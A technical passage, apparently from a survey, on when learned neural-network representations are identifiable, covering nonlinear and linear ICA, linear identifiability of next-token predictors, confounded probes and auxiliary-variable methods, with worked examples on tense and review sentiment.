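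One can remove the ambiguity by assuming more about the factors, for example that their distribution changes with an observed variable such as time, or by restricting the mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that with two factors and some further assumptions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* also proves an identifiability result for conformal maps, and *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves one for suitably sparse mixing, in which each observed variable depends on only some of the factors.

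Gresele and colleagues propose a weaker restriction than conformality, requiring only that the columns of the mixing's Jacobian be perpendicular. Small changes in different factors then move the activation in perpendicular directions. They show that this rules out many of the known counterexamples, but not that it always leaves a unique solution. The restriction can also rule out the correct model. In the review example, another hundred words of praise changes the activation by (1, 1) and another hundred words of complaint changes it by (1, 0), and these directions are not perpendicular.

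### Two models with the same activations

Squires and Ravikumar give a general framework for such problems that also covers noisy mixing. A model in their framework consists of a concept distribution, which specifies how common each concept value is, and a mixing kernel, which gives the probability of each activation given each concept value. Together, these determine the concept extractor, the posterior discussed earlier. An analyst without labels sees only how often each activation occurs and has to choose a model that reproduces these frequencies.

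Their simplest example has two concept values, two activations, A and B, and two models that each produce A half the time. The first model is the earlier tense example, in which present sentences always produce B but past sentences can produce either. In the second, the two concept values are equally common, and one always produces A while the other always produces B. The table lists the tense example as the partly noisy model, with past as its first value, and adds a third model that Squires and Ravikumar use in an appendix.

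| Model | Frequency of first value | Chance of A given first value | Chance of A given second value | Frequency of A | Chance of first value given A | Chance of first value given B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly noisy | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Noiseless | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Equally noisy for both values | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The last two columns are the extractors. Given activation B, both concept values are equally likely under the partly noisy model, but the noiseless model determines the value. This difference remains if the concept values are relabeled. Each model has three free parameters, listed first in its row, but the data determine only the frequency of A, so infinitely many other parameter settings fit the data equally well.

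In the noiseless model, all the variation in the activations comes from the concept, while in the partly noisy model the concept varies less and some of the variation comes from the mixing. Adding a random step to the noiseless model gives the partly noisy one. In this step, a past sentence takes the noiseless model's first value with probability 2/3 and its second value otherwise, while a present sentence always takes the second. Squires and Ravikumar prove that two models related by such a step always produce the same activations. The converse is false, because the partly noisy and equally noisy models produce the same activations but no such step leads from either to the other.

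### The intersection theorem

Squires and Ravikumar exclude such cases by restricting the mixing. It must be a continuous one-to-one function of the factors, optionally followed by noise. The noise must have the same distribution in every possible model and must not make different distributions identical. Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance meets both requirements. The two-state models are excluded because they differ in how much noise they contain.

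The assumptions about the factors permit a one-to-one change τ of the factors, such as a rotation, if τ turns some allowed distribution into another allowed distribution. The assumptions about the mixing permit τ if the mixing can compensate for it, meaning that some allowed mixings f and f′ satisfy f(u) = f′(τ(u)) for almost every u. By the intersection theorem, the models are identifiable up to a group of changes, such as the reorderings, if that group contains every change that both sets of assumptions permit. The theorem also requires that all allowed factor distributions assign probability zero to the same sets and have the whole space of factor values as their support.

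The proof for noiseless mixing starts with two allowed models, with mixings f and f′, that produce the same distribution of activations. For each factor value u in the first model, let τ(u) be the factor value that gives the same activation in the second. Then f(u) = f′(τ(u)), so the assumptions about the mixing permit τ. Because the activations have the same distribution in both models, τ also turns the first model's factor distribution into the second's, so the assumptions about the factors permit it too. The two models can therefore differ only by a transformation that both sets of assumptions permit.

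In the review example, replacing praise and complaint with the rescaled length and share gives another pair of independent exponential factors, so the assumptions about the factors permit the change. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible map, it can compensate for the change, but a linear mixing cannot, because the change is not linear. Praise and complaint meet the linearity requirement, since the total u₁ + u₂ and the praise u₁ are both linear in them.

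### Linear independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent factors behind observed data. Linear ICA assumes that z = Au, where z is the observed data, u contains the factors, and the columns of A are linearly independent. Without the assumption that the factors are independent, we could replace u with Mu for any invertible matrix M, because replacing A with AM⁻¹ would leave z unchanged.

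Suppose the factors are also independent and have variance 1. Their covariance matrix is then the identity, and a linear change with matrix T turns it into TTᵀ. The new factors must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, so TTᵀ must be the identity, which makes T a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. If the factors are Gaussian, every such T keeps them independent, so these assumptions can't narrow T down further.

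If at most one factor is Gaussian, nearly all of these changes destroy independence. To see why in the case of two factors, rotate them by an angle θ and call the results v₁ and v₂. If v₁ and v₂ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of v₁ plus a function of v₂. Differentiating it once with respect to each variable must therefore give zero. Suppose the densities p₁ and p₂ of the original factors are positive and smooth. Then this derivative equals

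cos θ · sin θ · (d₁(u₁) − d₂(u₂)),

where d₁ and d₂ are the second derivatives of log p₁ and log p₂. It is zero everywhere if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, in which case the rotation only swaps the factors or changes their signs. Otherwise d₁(u₁) has to equal d₂(u₂) for all u₁ and u₂, which is possible only if both are the same constant. A density whose logarithm has a constant second derivative is Gaussian, so both factors would have to be Gaussian.

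Hyvärinen and colleagues give a version of this proof for any number of factors. Squires and Ravikumar instead use a theorem of Darmois, which states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. They conclude that the factors are identifiable up to reordering, but they overlook sign flips. Replacing a factor u with −u preserves its variance, independence and non-Gaussianity, and negating the corresponding column of A cancels the change. The factors are therefore identifiable up to reordering and sign, as Hyvärinen and colleagues' theorem states. Without the convention that the factors have variance 1, their scale is also undetermined.

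Darmois's theorem does not require densities, so it also covers two-valued factors such as tense and sentiment. In the earlier example, principal component analysis returned the coordinates 2(u₁ + u₂) and u₁ − u₂. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other is zero. Linear ICA would therefore exclude them and return tense and sentiment, up to order and sign.

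We can find the factors by looking for the weighted sums of activations that are least Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. For the review example, we can measure how far a sum is from Gaussian with excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian variable and 6 for an exponential one. We rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, then compute the excess kurtosis along every direction. At an angle θ from the direction of praise, it is 6(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This equals 6 in the directions of praise and complaint and falls to 3 halfway between them, so the two maxima are the directions of the factors.

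Nelson and colleagues tested whether ICA makes the activations of separately trained networks more similar by applying it to each network and then matching the resulting coordinates. The error between the two Pythia runs fell from 0.219 to 0.202, a quarter of the improvement from the best rotation. For the masked autoencoders it fell from 0.197 to 0.145, or 59% of the improvement from the best rotation. ICA finds its coordinates for each network separately, whereas finding the best rotation requires the activations of both networks on the same inputs.

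Nelson and colleagues also tested structural identifiability on four image datasets with known factors. Their theorem for this setting assumes independent, non-Gaussian factors and a smooth generator that roughly preserves distances. Under these assumptions, an autoencoder recovers the factors up to a rotation and a small error if it reconstructs the data perfectly and its decoder also roughly preserves distances. ICA then removes the rotation. They scored how far each coordinate depends on a single factor, with 1 as the maximum. ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best of three specialised methods scored 0.59. But they used labels to choose the training settings for their autoencoders, so the experiments do not solve the problem Locatello and colleagues found, that it is difficult to select good models without labels.

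Linear ICA always returns uncorrelated coordinates, so it cannot recover tense and sentiment exactly from a language model's activations if praise is in the present tense more often than complaint is. It also needs at least as many dimensions as factors, so it cannot handle superposition. Squires and Ravikumar also apply the intersection theorem to sparse dictionaries, where the assumption that few factors are active at once replaces independence and allows more factors than dimensions.

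## What training to predict determines about a representation

Training adjusts a network's activations until they support good predictions, so they are not an arbitrary mixture of latent factors. For a language model's last layer, this requirement determines the activations up to multiplication by an invertible matrix. The proof is simple algebra, but the result is exact only for models that make identical predictions.

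### Equal predictions and linearly related activations

A language model has an output vector w_y for every token y in its vocabulary. To predict what follows a text x, it takes the last layer's activation Φ(x), computes the score w_y·Φ(x) for each token (the sum of the products of their coordinates), and converts the scores to probabilities:

p(y | x) = e^(w_y·Φ(x)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of e^(w_y·Φ(x)) over all tokens. Many classifiers end in the same way, with classes in place of tokens.

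Suppose a second model, with activations Φ′ and output vectors w′, gives the same probabilities after every text. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, compare the two models through ratios of probabilities. If y₀ is any fixed reference token, Z(x) cancels from the ratio:

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = (w_y − w_y₀)·Φ(x).

The left side is the same for both models, so

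(w_y − w_y₀)·Φ(x) = (w′_y − w′_y₀)·Φ′(x).

This gives one equation per token. If the activations have n coordinates, we choose n tokens besides y₀ and make the differences w_y − w_y₀ the columns of an n × n matrix V. We build V′ from the second model in the same way. The n equations become

VᵀΦ(x) = V′ᵀΦ′(x),

and if V and V′ are invertible,

Φ(x) = AΦ′(x), where A = (Vᵀ)⁻¹V′ᵀ.

Because the matrix A does not depend on x, the same matrix converts the second model's activations into the first model's for every text, even if the earlier layers of the two networks have nothing in common.

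Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that V and V′ be invertible the diversity condition. Meeting it takes at least n + 1 tokens, so a model with 2,048 coordinates needs 2,049 tokens with sufficiently varied output vectors. This is easy with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and randomly drawn output vectors satisfy the condition with probability one. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 coordinates cannot satisfy it, because its output vectors have at most nine independent differences. Its predictions therefore leave at least 503 dimensions of the activation undetermined.

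When the condition holds, a linear probe that works on one model has an equivalent on the other. If v holds the probe weights for Φ, then v·Φ(x) = (Aᵀv)·Φ′(x), so the weights Aᵀv applied to Φ′ give the same score on every text. So the model's predictions determine whether a linear probe can recover tense from the last layer. But A can change lengths and angles, so directions for tense and aspect that are perpendicular in one model may not be perpendicular in the other, and a neuron in one may correspond to a mixture of many neurons in the other. The theorem establishes statistical but not structural identifiability.

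### Models of different widths

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to models of different widths and to models that violate the diversity condition. For example, if a model's activations have two coordinates and its three tokens have output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the scores depend only on the first coordinate. The second could be the length of the text or the cube of that length without changing any probability. A linear relation between two such models can therefore hold only for the part of the activation that affects the scores.

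The size of that part is the rank of a table with a row for every text, a column for every token and the log ratio log [p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x)] in each cell. This rank, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity, is 1 in the example, so a model with a single coordinate could make the same predictions. They prove that two models of any widths give the same probabilities exactly when they have the same effective complexity, an invertible linear map relates the contributing parts of their activations, and a compatible one relates the contributing parts of their output vectors.

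This implies that some linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text. In some models, the log odds of "yes" against "no" may be a linear function of the activation from before the question, plus a constant. A linear probe on that activation then predicts the model's answer. If the probe uses only the contributing part of the activation, every other model with the same predictions has such a probe too. The theorem doesn't explain why a language model would have this property.

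Parallel directions also have a meaning in terms of predictions. Within the contributing part, the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" differ in the same direction as those of "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when

log [p(easy | x)/p(easiest | x)] = β·log [p(lucky | x)/p(luckiest | x)]

for some nonzero β and every text x. This is a strict requirement, since the same β has to work after "The exam was the" and after "You won again, you are so". Outside the contributing part, the directions can differ between models that make identical predictions.

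### How closely trained models agree

Roeder and colleagues compared trained networks using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of one network's coordinates that correlate best with linear combinations of the other's. An average correlation of 1 indicates a perfect linear relation. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional activations, the average correlation between two runs reached 1 after about 4,000 training steps. For networks trained on small photographs, the correlation rose with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

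They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Across models, the last layers were more strongly correlated than any of the three earlier layers they examined. This agrees with the theory but tests it only loosely, because the four models have different widths and make different predictions.

Two models trained on the same data may still make different predictions. Marconato and colleagues note that a model may be too narrow to match the true distribution, and that softmax gives every continuation a positive probability, even those that never occur in real text. Nelson and colleagues point out that the models can make equal predictions without matching the true distribution if they share a unique best approximation to it. The best approximation is unique under mild conditions when the output vectors are fixed, but training changes them too.

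Uniqueness can then fail. Suppose the activation has only one coordinate, and there are three equally common texts and three tokens. After each text, the token with the same number has probability 80% and the other two have 10% each. Permuting the labels 1, 2 and 3 of both texts and tokens in a best model gives another best model. A one-coordinate model can treat the three labels alike only if it gives every token a probability of one third, and other one-coordinate models predict better than that. So there are several best models, and their predictions differ.

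### Classifiers that recover latent factors

Agreement between models becomes recovery of the latent factors if the factors themselves could serve as the activations of a perfect model. Reizinger and colleagues proved a result of this kind for classifiers in 2024, and Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, build on it. They assume that a continuous, invertible generator produces the input from latent factors u, and that the true probability of label y is proportional to e^(w*_y·u) for some vectors w*_y. If a classifier with activations f(u) = Φ(G(u)) predicts these probabilities perfectly, the earlier algebra gives

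(w_y − w_y₀)·f(u) = (w*_y − w*_y₀)·u.

It follows that f(u) = Au + ν(u), where A is a matrix and ν(u) has no effect on the predictions. The classifier has inverted a nonlinear generator up to a linear map, although it was not trained on the value of any factor.

The labels determine which factors a classifier recovers. Suppose a review contains an amount of praise and an amount of complaint, and the log odds of the label "favourable" are twice the praise minus twice the complaint. A classifier trained on this label recovers only the difference between the two amounts. Recovering both requires at least three classes, with log ratios that weight praise and complaint differently. If the log odds instead depended on the logarithm of the praise, the classifier would recover that logarithm, up to a linear map. Under the theorem, the classifier therefore recovers the factors in whichever form makes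 the log odds linear, which may not be the form people prefer.

The activation also needs at least as many dimensions as the rank of the differences between the vectors w*_y. Zhou and Klindt prove that with fewer dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In their experiments, where the required rank was eight, a nonlinear encoder with two, four or six dimensions predicted better than a linear one for each of three factor distributions. With eight or more dimensions, both were almost perfect. A language model's last layer has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so if accurate prediction requires a rank above the layer's width, the guarantee of linear recovery does not apply.

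Networks trained on photographs show some evidence of linear structure. According to Nelson and colleagues, Reizinger and colleagues found that linear read-outs can recover concepts from one such network, but did not show that separate coordinates encode separate concepts. Klindt and colleagues added an image classifier's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball, and found that the sum resembled the activation for a picture of both. Over ten examples, the resemblance was significantly greater than a baseline when measured on activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not on pixels (p ≈ 0.88). Linear recovery would produce this additivity, but ten examples of combined objects test only a small part of a claim about all latent factors.

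### Why one neuron might encode one factor

The matrix A generally mixes the factors, so each neuron would respond to several of them. Zhou and Klindt give conditions under which each neuron instead encodes a single factor. They assume that, within each class, the factors are independent and exponentially distributed, with rates that depend on the class. The factors are sparse in the sense that small values are common and large ones rare. If the classes are equally common and the product of the rates is the same for every class, Bayes' theorem gives label probabilities of the required form.

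They also assume that there are as many neurons as factors, that activations are never negative, and that the total variance of the activations within classes is fixed. Finally, they assume that training selects a network with the smallest mean squared activation among those that predict best. Under these assumptions, every neuron equals one factor multiplied by a positive constant.

Suppose, for example, that praise and complaint are independent exponential variables with mean 1. A neuron that encodes only praise has variance 1 and a mean square of 2. A neuron that encodes (praise + complaint)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean square is 3 because its mean is larger. Mixing factors with positive weights therefore raises the mean square. If negative activations were possible, a second neuron could encode (praise − complaint)/√2, with a mean square of only 1. The mean squares of the two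 mixed neurons would then total 4, the same as for two pure ones. The variance must also be fixed, because otherwise the network could shrink all its activations and enlarge its output vectors to compensate.

In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, Zhou and Klindt measured the average correlation between each factor and its best-matching neuron, pairing each neuron with one factor. Only three of ten runs reached 0.9 within a million training steps without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but all ten did with a weight decay of 0.03. Networks whose neurons could be negative still scored 0.968 with this penalty, which the theorem doesn't explain. Giving the factors random signs reduced the score to 0.049, so non-negative factors mattered much more than non-negative neurons in this experiment.

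A second theorem covers networks with more factors than dimensions. Suppose that at most k factors are active at once and that the labels depend on the factors u only through a shorter vector A*u. If every set of 2k columns of A* is linearly independent, the same is true of the classifier's A. A sparse decoder that is given A can then recover u, as in compressed sensing. In a test that compressed 16 factors into eight dimensions, such a decoder recovered them almost perfectly with up to three active. A method that learned the directions from activations alone found factors whose average correlation with the true ones was about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time, and it did worse with two or three.

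The true factors of real networks are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If neurons in different networks encode the same factors, the most selective neurons in one network should have close matches in another. A neuron's selectivity correlated positively with how closely its best match resembled it in all 12 comparisons among four vision models, and more weakly among three language models. Recordings from two macaques gave correlations of 0.158 and 0.135, neither statistically significant. Networks trained on similar data might also share selective neurons for other reasons, so these results only weakly support the theorem's account.

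### Log posteriors over discrete concepts

Concepts in text are often discrete, and a text may leave their values uncertain. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, therefore relate activations to the posterior distribution of the concepts. In their model, a combination c of concept values, such as "French, past, favourable", generates both the text x and the next token y. Once c is known, x gives no further information about y. They conclude that

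Φ(x) ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists log p(c | x) for every combination c, and A and b do not depend on the text. For "The actors hit every note", the activation would then reflect that both tenses are possible.

Bayes' theorem leads to their formula. For every combination c,

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y).

We average this over c with weights p(c | y) and subtract the corresponding equation for the reference token y₀. The left side becomes (w_y − w_y₀)·Φ(x). On the right, the first term gives a constant, the second a weighted sum of the log posteriors, and the third an error term. We repeat this for n tokens and invert Vᵀ to get the formula, plus an error. This step is exact, so the theorem is useful only if the error is small.

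The derivation already makes demands on the model and the text. The model must predict perfectly and satisfy the diversity condition. The concepts must include everything in the text that helps to predict the next token, so a text that repeats a telephone number needs a concept for every digit. To make the error small, Liu and colleagues add three conditions:

- The text and the next token together must almost determine the concepts, so that the most probable combination has probability 1 − ε with ε close to zero. Liu and colleagues themselves mention that a speaker's intent or tone may not be visible in the text.
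- Replacing y₀ with y must barely change the overall distribution of concepts. The total variation distance between p(c | y) and p(c | y₀) must be much smaller than 1/|log ε|, which is about 0.14 when ε = 0.001. This is plausible for "the" and "a" but not for "wonderful" and "dreadful".
- For every combination c, log p(c | x, y) and log p(c | x, y₀) must differ by at most δ, and δ must be close to zero.

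The condition on δ is the most troublesome. By Bayes' theorem, the difference it restricts equals the log odds of y against y₀ given c, minus their log odds given x. Suppose "wonderful" is 20 times as likely as "dreadful" in a favourable review and one-twentieth as likely in an unfavourable one. The log odds given the sentiment are then about 3 and −3. The log odds given the text must differ from at least one of these by about 3 or more, so δ is at least about 3 for any text that leaves both sentiments possible. A small δ requires tokens whose odds barely depend on the concepts. The odds then barely vary between texts either, and because they determine the activation, it also barely varies unless V is nearly singular.

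Liu and colleagues interpret the condition as applying only to the combinations relevant to a given text. Read this way, the condition is more plausible, but it places no limit on the other combinations, which also contribute to the error.

The approximation can fail. Suppose, for example, that the vocabulary contains only "wonderful" and "dreadful", with the odds above, and the activation has one coordinate equal to their log odds. Let q be the probability that the review is favourable, given the text.

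| q | Log odds of "favourable" | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.83 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.81 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2.98 |

The activation cannot exceed 3.00, because "dreadful" has a probability of 1/21 even in a review known to be favourable. The relation is close to linear while the sentiment is uncertain and flattens as the text makes the sentiment clearer. A probe with a threshold of 0 still always picks the more probable sentiment, so a linear probe can read a concept even where the log-posterior formula is inaccurate.

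The experiments mostly test linear readability too. Liu and colleagues generated binary data from random networks of concepts and trained models to predict hidden parts of it. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when more observed variables carried information about them. They also tested language models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families on 27 pairs of inputs, with the two inputs in each pair differing in a single binary concept. Each concept's classifier weights aligned much more closely with the difference between the activations in its own pair than with the differences in other pairs.

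Liu and colleagues predicted this pattern, but it is weak evidence for log posteriors because a classifier trained to separate two activations tends to align with the difference between them, and, as noted earlier, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The researchers also compared the classifiers' probabilities with the features of four kinds of sparse autoencoder. The average correlation with the best-matching feature was below 0.8 for all four.

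### Nearly equal predictions

Real models' predictions agree only approximately, which guarantees much less about their representations than exact agreement would. Nelson and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues, who showed that two models can have a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token distributions and still have dissimilar activations in the last layer. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities, so large disagreements about improbable tokens contribute very little.

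For example, suppose one coordinate of the activation affects only the score of a rare token, and the token's log odds against all others equal this coordinate. If the coordinate is −15 in one model and −25 in another, the token's probability is about 3 in ten million in the first model and 1 in a hundred billion in the second. The KL divergence between their predictions is less than three millionths of a nat (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The second model's coordinate could instead vary between −25 and −15 with any property of the text, in any nonlinear way, without making the divergence any larger. No linear map would then relate the two coordinates, although the predictions would be nearly identical.

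The usual training loss exceeds its minimum by the average KL divergence of the model's predictions from the true distribution. Two models can have almost the same loss but quite different activations, because training hardly penalises such differences. Nielsen and colleagues give another measure of distance between models' predictions, and models that are close by that measure do have similar activations.

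### Earlier layers

The algebra for the last layer does not apply to earlier layers, because more nonlinear steps follow them. Nelson and colleagues instead assume that the remaining layers distort distances very little. Suppose the map h from an earlier layer's activation to the network's output changes small distances by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. If two training runs compute the same outputs, we can go from the first run's activations to the second's by applying the first run's h and then inverting the second's. This changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)².

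A theorem on maps that nearly preserve distances then implies that some rigid motion, such as a rotation, brings the two sets of activations to within

c_n·√(2L + L²)·Δ

of each other. Here Δ is the largest distance between two activations, and c_n depends only on the number of dimensions n. The square root is about 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, but Nelson and colleagues give c₃ ≈ 18.8, and c_n never decreases as n grows. In three dimensions, the bound is therefore about 2.7Δ for L = 0.01 and 8.6Δ for L = 0.1. Simply shifting one set so that both runs agree on a single input keeps all the other activations within little more than 2Δ of each other, so these bounds give no information. To bring the bound below Δ, L would have to be less than about 0.0014.

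Language models don't fit the assumptions well. The proof requires the activations to fill a convex region, but a language model can produce only finitely many. The smallest distances that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B also imply that the layers between the first and the last stretch some distances several hundredfold. Rescaling the layers could remove a uniform stretch, but not one that varies by direction.

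The proof also assumes that both runs have the same outputs. Nelson and colleagues apply it to language models by treating the last layer's activations as the output, but the two runs' activations agree only up to the matrix A. That matrix can stretch some directions far more than others, and the bound does not account for this stretching.

Some evidence supports the qualitative prediction that less distortion makes the activations of separate runs more similar. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and varied the slope of the activation function for negative inputs, which controls how much the decoder can distort distances. Pairs with less distortion had more similar activations after alignment by the best rigid motion.

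### Independent component analysis after training

Even when theory determines a representation up to a linear map or a rotation, its individual coordinates remain arbitrary. Nelson and colleagues prove that independent component analysis (ICA) can leave only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined. Their error bound is Kε + K′ε² if the original activations agreed to within ε, where K and K′ depend on the covariance of the activations and on how sharply ICA's objective picks out its optimum.

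In practice, ICA achieves only part of the best rotation's improvement. For two Pythia models it achieved a quarter, as described earlier. For the last layers of two ResNet-18 image classifiers, it reduced the average error from 0.382 to 0.312 of the diameter of the set of activations, while the best rotation reduced it to 0.206. ICA therefore achieved 40% of the best rotation's improvement without comparing the two networks' activations.

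Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. A classifier had to distinguish cells with a disabled gene from unaltered cells on plates not used in its training. This is difficult because plates also differ for technical reasons. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table gives the results for three of the six genes. Whitening rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

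| Gene | Original activations | Whitened | Whitened, random rotation | Whitened, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |

The last three columns contain the same information, since a rotation is reversible. But the classifier was made of decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so it works better when a single coordinate captures the relevant biological difference. ICA did better than both whitening alone and a random rotation for all six genes, although its average gain over whitening was only about 0.015.

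## Finding particular concepts with labels, environments or paired inputs

Independent component analysis uses only activations, so it needs strong assumptions about the factors. An analyst often also knows something about the inputs, such as the tense of each sentence, the website it came from, or another sentence that differs from it in only a few ways. This information can replace some of the assumptions.

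### Labels and confounding

If we know a concept's value for every input in a sample, we can find a read-out by ordinary regression or classification, and the labels rule out rotations. The remaining problem is confounding. If most of the praise in the training reviews is in the past tense, a probe for tense may rely partly on sentiment.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when tense alone would classify every training sentence correctly. Their result concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes tense, with positive values for past, and the second encodes sentiment, with positive values for praise. The training sentences have activations (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3,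 1). The first coordinate alone separates past from present, with the nearest points at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The sum of the two coordinates also separates them, and increases this distance to 1.41. The max-margin probe therefore gives tense and sentiment equal weight, and would classify a past-tense sentence at (1, −2) as present.

Such a probe also works poorly for removing a concept. If we subtract from each activation its component along the probe's direction, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both move to the origin and lose their sentiment. The other two move to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), which still reveal the tense. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, repeating this projection removed more of the features needed for the main task when that task was more correlated with the concept, and eventually the main classifier did no better than chance.

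In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) looked for confounding in ResNet50, an image classifier. For each of 148 concepts, such as horses, they trained a probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then collected images without horses that the probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other images without horses. The second probes were trained without any images of their concept, but detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62.

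Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show how heavily. The first probe selected the second probe's training images, so the second probe's direction would partly resemble the first's even if the first probe's mistakes were due to random noise.

The usual remedy is to train on data in which the concepts vary separately. In the example above, adding sentences at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) makes the max-margin probe ignore sentiment. Labels cannot separate two concepts that coincide in every available input.

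### An observed auxiliary variable

Suppose nobody has labelled the reviews, but we know which website each one came from. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) showed that such an auxiliary variable can make nonlinear mixing identifiable. The variable could also be the time, a class label or the text that accompanies an image. We can call each of its values an environment. Identifiability requires the factors to be independent within each environment and their distributions to differ enough between environments.

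Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) give a precise condition in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. They assume that the mixing f is one-to-one and that, in environment e, factor uᵢ has a density proportional to

Qᵢ(uᵢ)·exp(Σⱼ λᵢⱼ(e)·Tᵢⱼ(uᵢ)),

where j runs from 1 to k. The functions Q and T are the same in every environment, and only the coefficients λ change. For a Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both change, k is 2 and the two functions T are u and u². With n factors, each environment has nk coefficients. The theorem requires nk + 1 environments whose coefficient vectors become linearly independent once we subtract the first environment's vector from the others. Ten such Gaussian factors would therefore require 21 websites.

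The proof uses the same algebra as the theorem about next-token predictors, with environments in place of tokens. Without noise, comparing environment e with a reference environment e₀ gives

log [p(z | e)/p(z | e₀)] = Σᵢⱼ (λᵢⱼ(e) − λᵢⱼ(e₀))·Tᵢⱼ(uᵢ) + a constant for each e.

The Q terms cancel, and so does the effect of f on the density. Any other model that fits the data has the same left side, so, as before, the two models' values of T differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift.

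That linear map can still mix the factors. If the factors are Gaussian with variance 1 and only their means change between websites, we can rotate the factors and their means together and fit the data equally well. Changes in variance prevent this. Suppose two factors both have variance 1 on one website but variances of 1 and 4 on another. After a 45-degree rotation, they are still independent on the first website, but their covariance on the second is ±1.5. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that if k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, only the order of the factors and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each remain undetermined. The same holds for k = 1 if T is not monotonic, as when only the variances change.

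They tested the method on simulated data with five factors and 40 environments of 1,000 samples each. Its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between matched true and recovered factors, was above 0.95. Three autoencoders that ignored the environment recovered the factors poorly.

The assumption that factors are independent within each environment is hard to justify for text. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that it prevents the model from capturing dependencies between factors. For example, long reviews on a single website may contain both more praise and more complaint than short ones. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their original claim that the theorem covers discrete observations after finding an error in the proof. The theorem also requires more environments as the total number of factors grows, including factors nobody wants to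 recover.

### Concepts as affine subspaces

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, avoid this last problem by recovering only chosen concepts. They define a concept as a linear map A on the latent vector u. The concept has the value b for inputs whose latent vectors satisfy Au = b. These vectors form an affine subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. An atomic concept's value is a single number, a·u, for some vector a. The latent vectors need not be the true causes of the data, and the map from them to the inputs can be any differentiable one-to-one function.

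The analyst needs one unfiltered dataset and several filtered ones. A filtered dataset might contain reviews with about 100 words of praise. Rajendran and colleagues model the filter as selecting inputs for which a noisy measurement of a·u equals b. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the log ratio of the filtered density to the unfiltered one is

−(a·u)²/(2σ²) + b(a·u)/σ² + a constant.

The unfiltered distribution cancels, so it can have any density, and the concepts can depend on each other. If a dataset is filtered on several atomic concepts, their terms are added together.

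For example, let p and q be the amounts of praise and complaint in hundreds of words, and let σ = 1. We filter one dataset for p near 1, another for q near 1, and a third for p near 2 and q near 3. The first log ratio is −(p − 1)²/2 plus a constant, which determines how far p is from 1 but not in which direction. The second does the same for q. If we add the first two log ratios and subtract the third, the squares cancel and leave −p − 2q plus a constant, which provides the missing information about direction.

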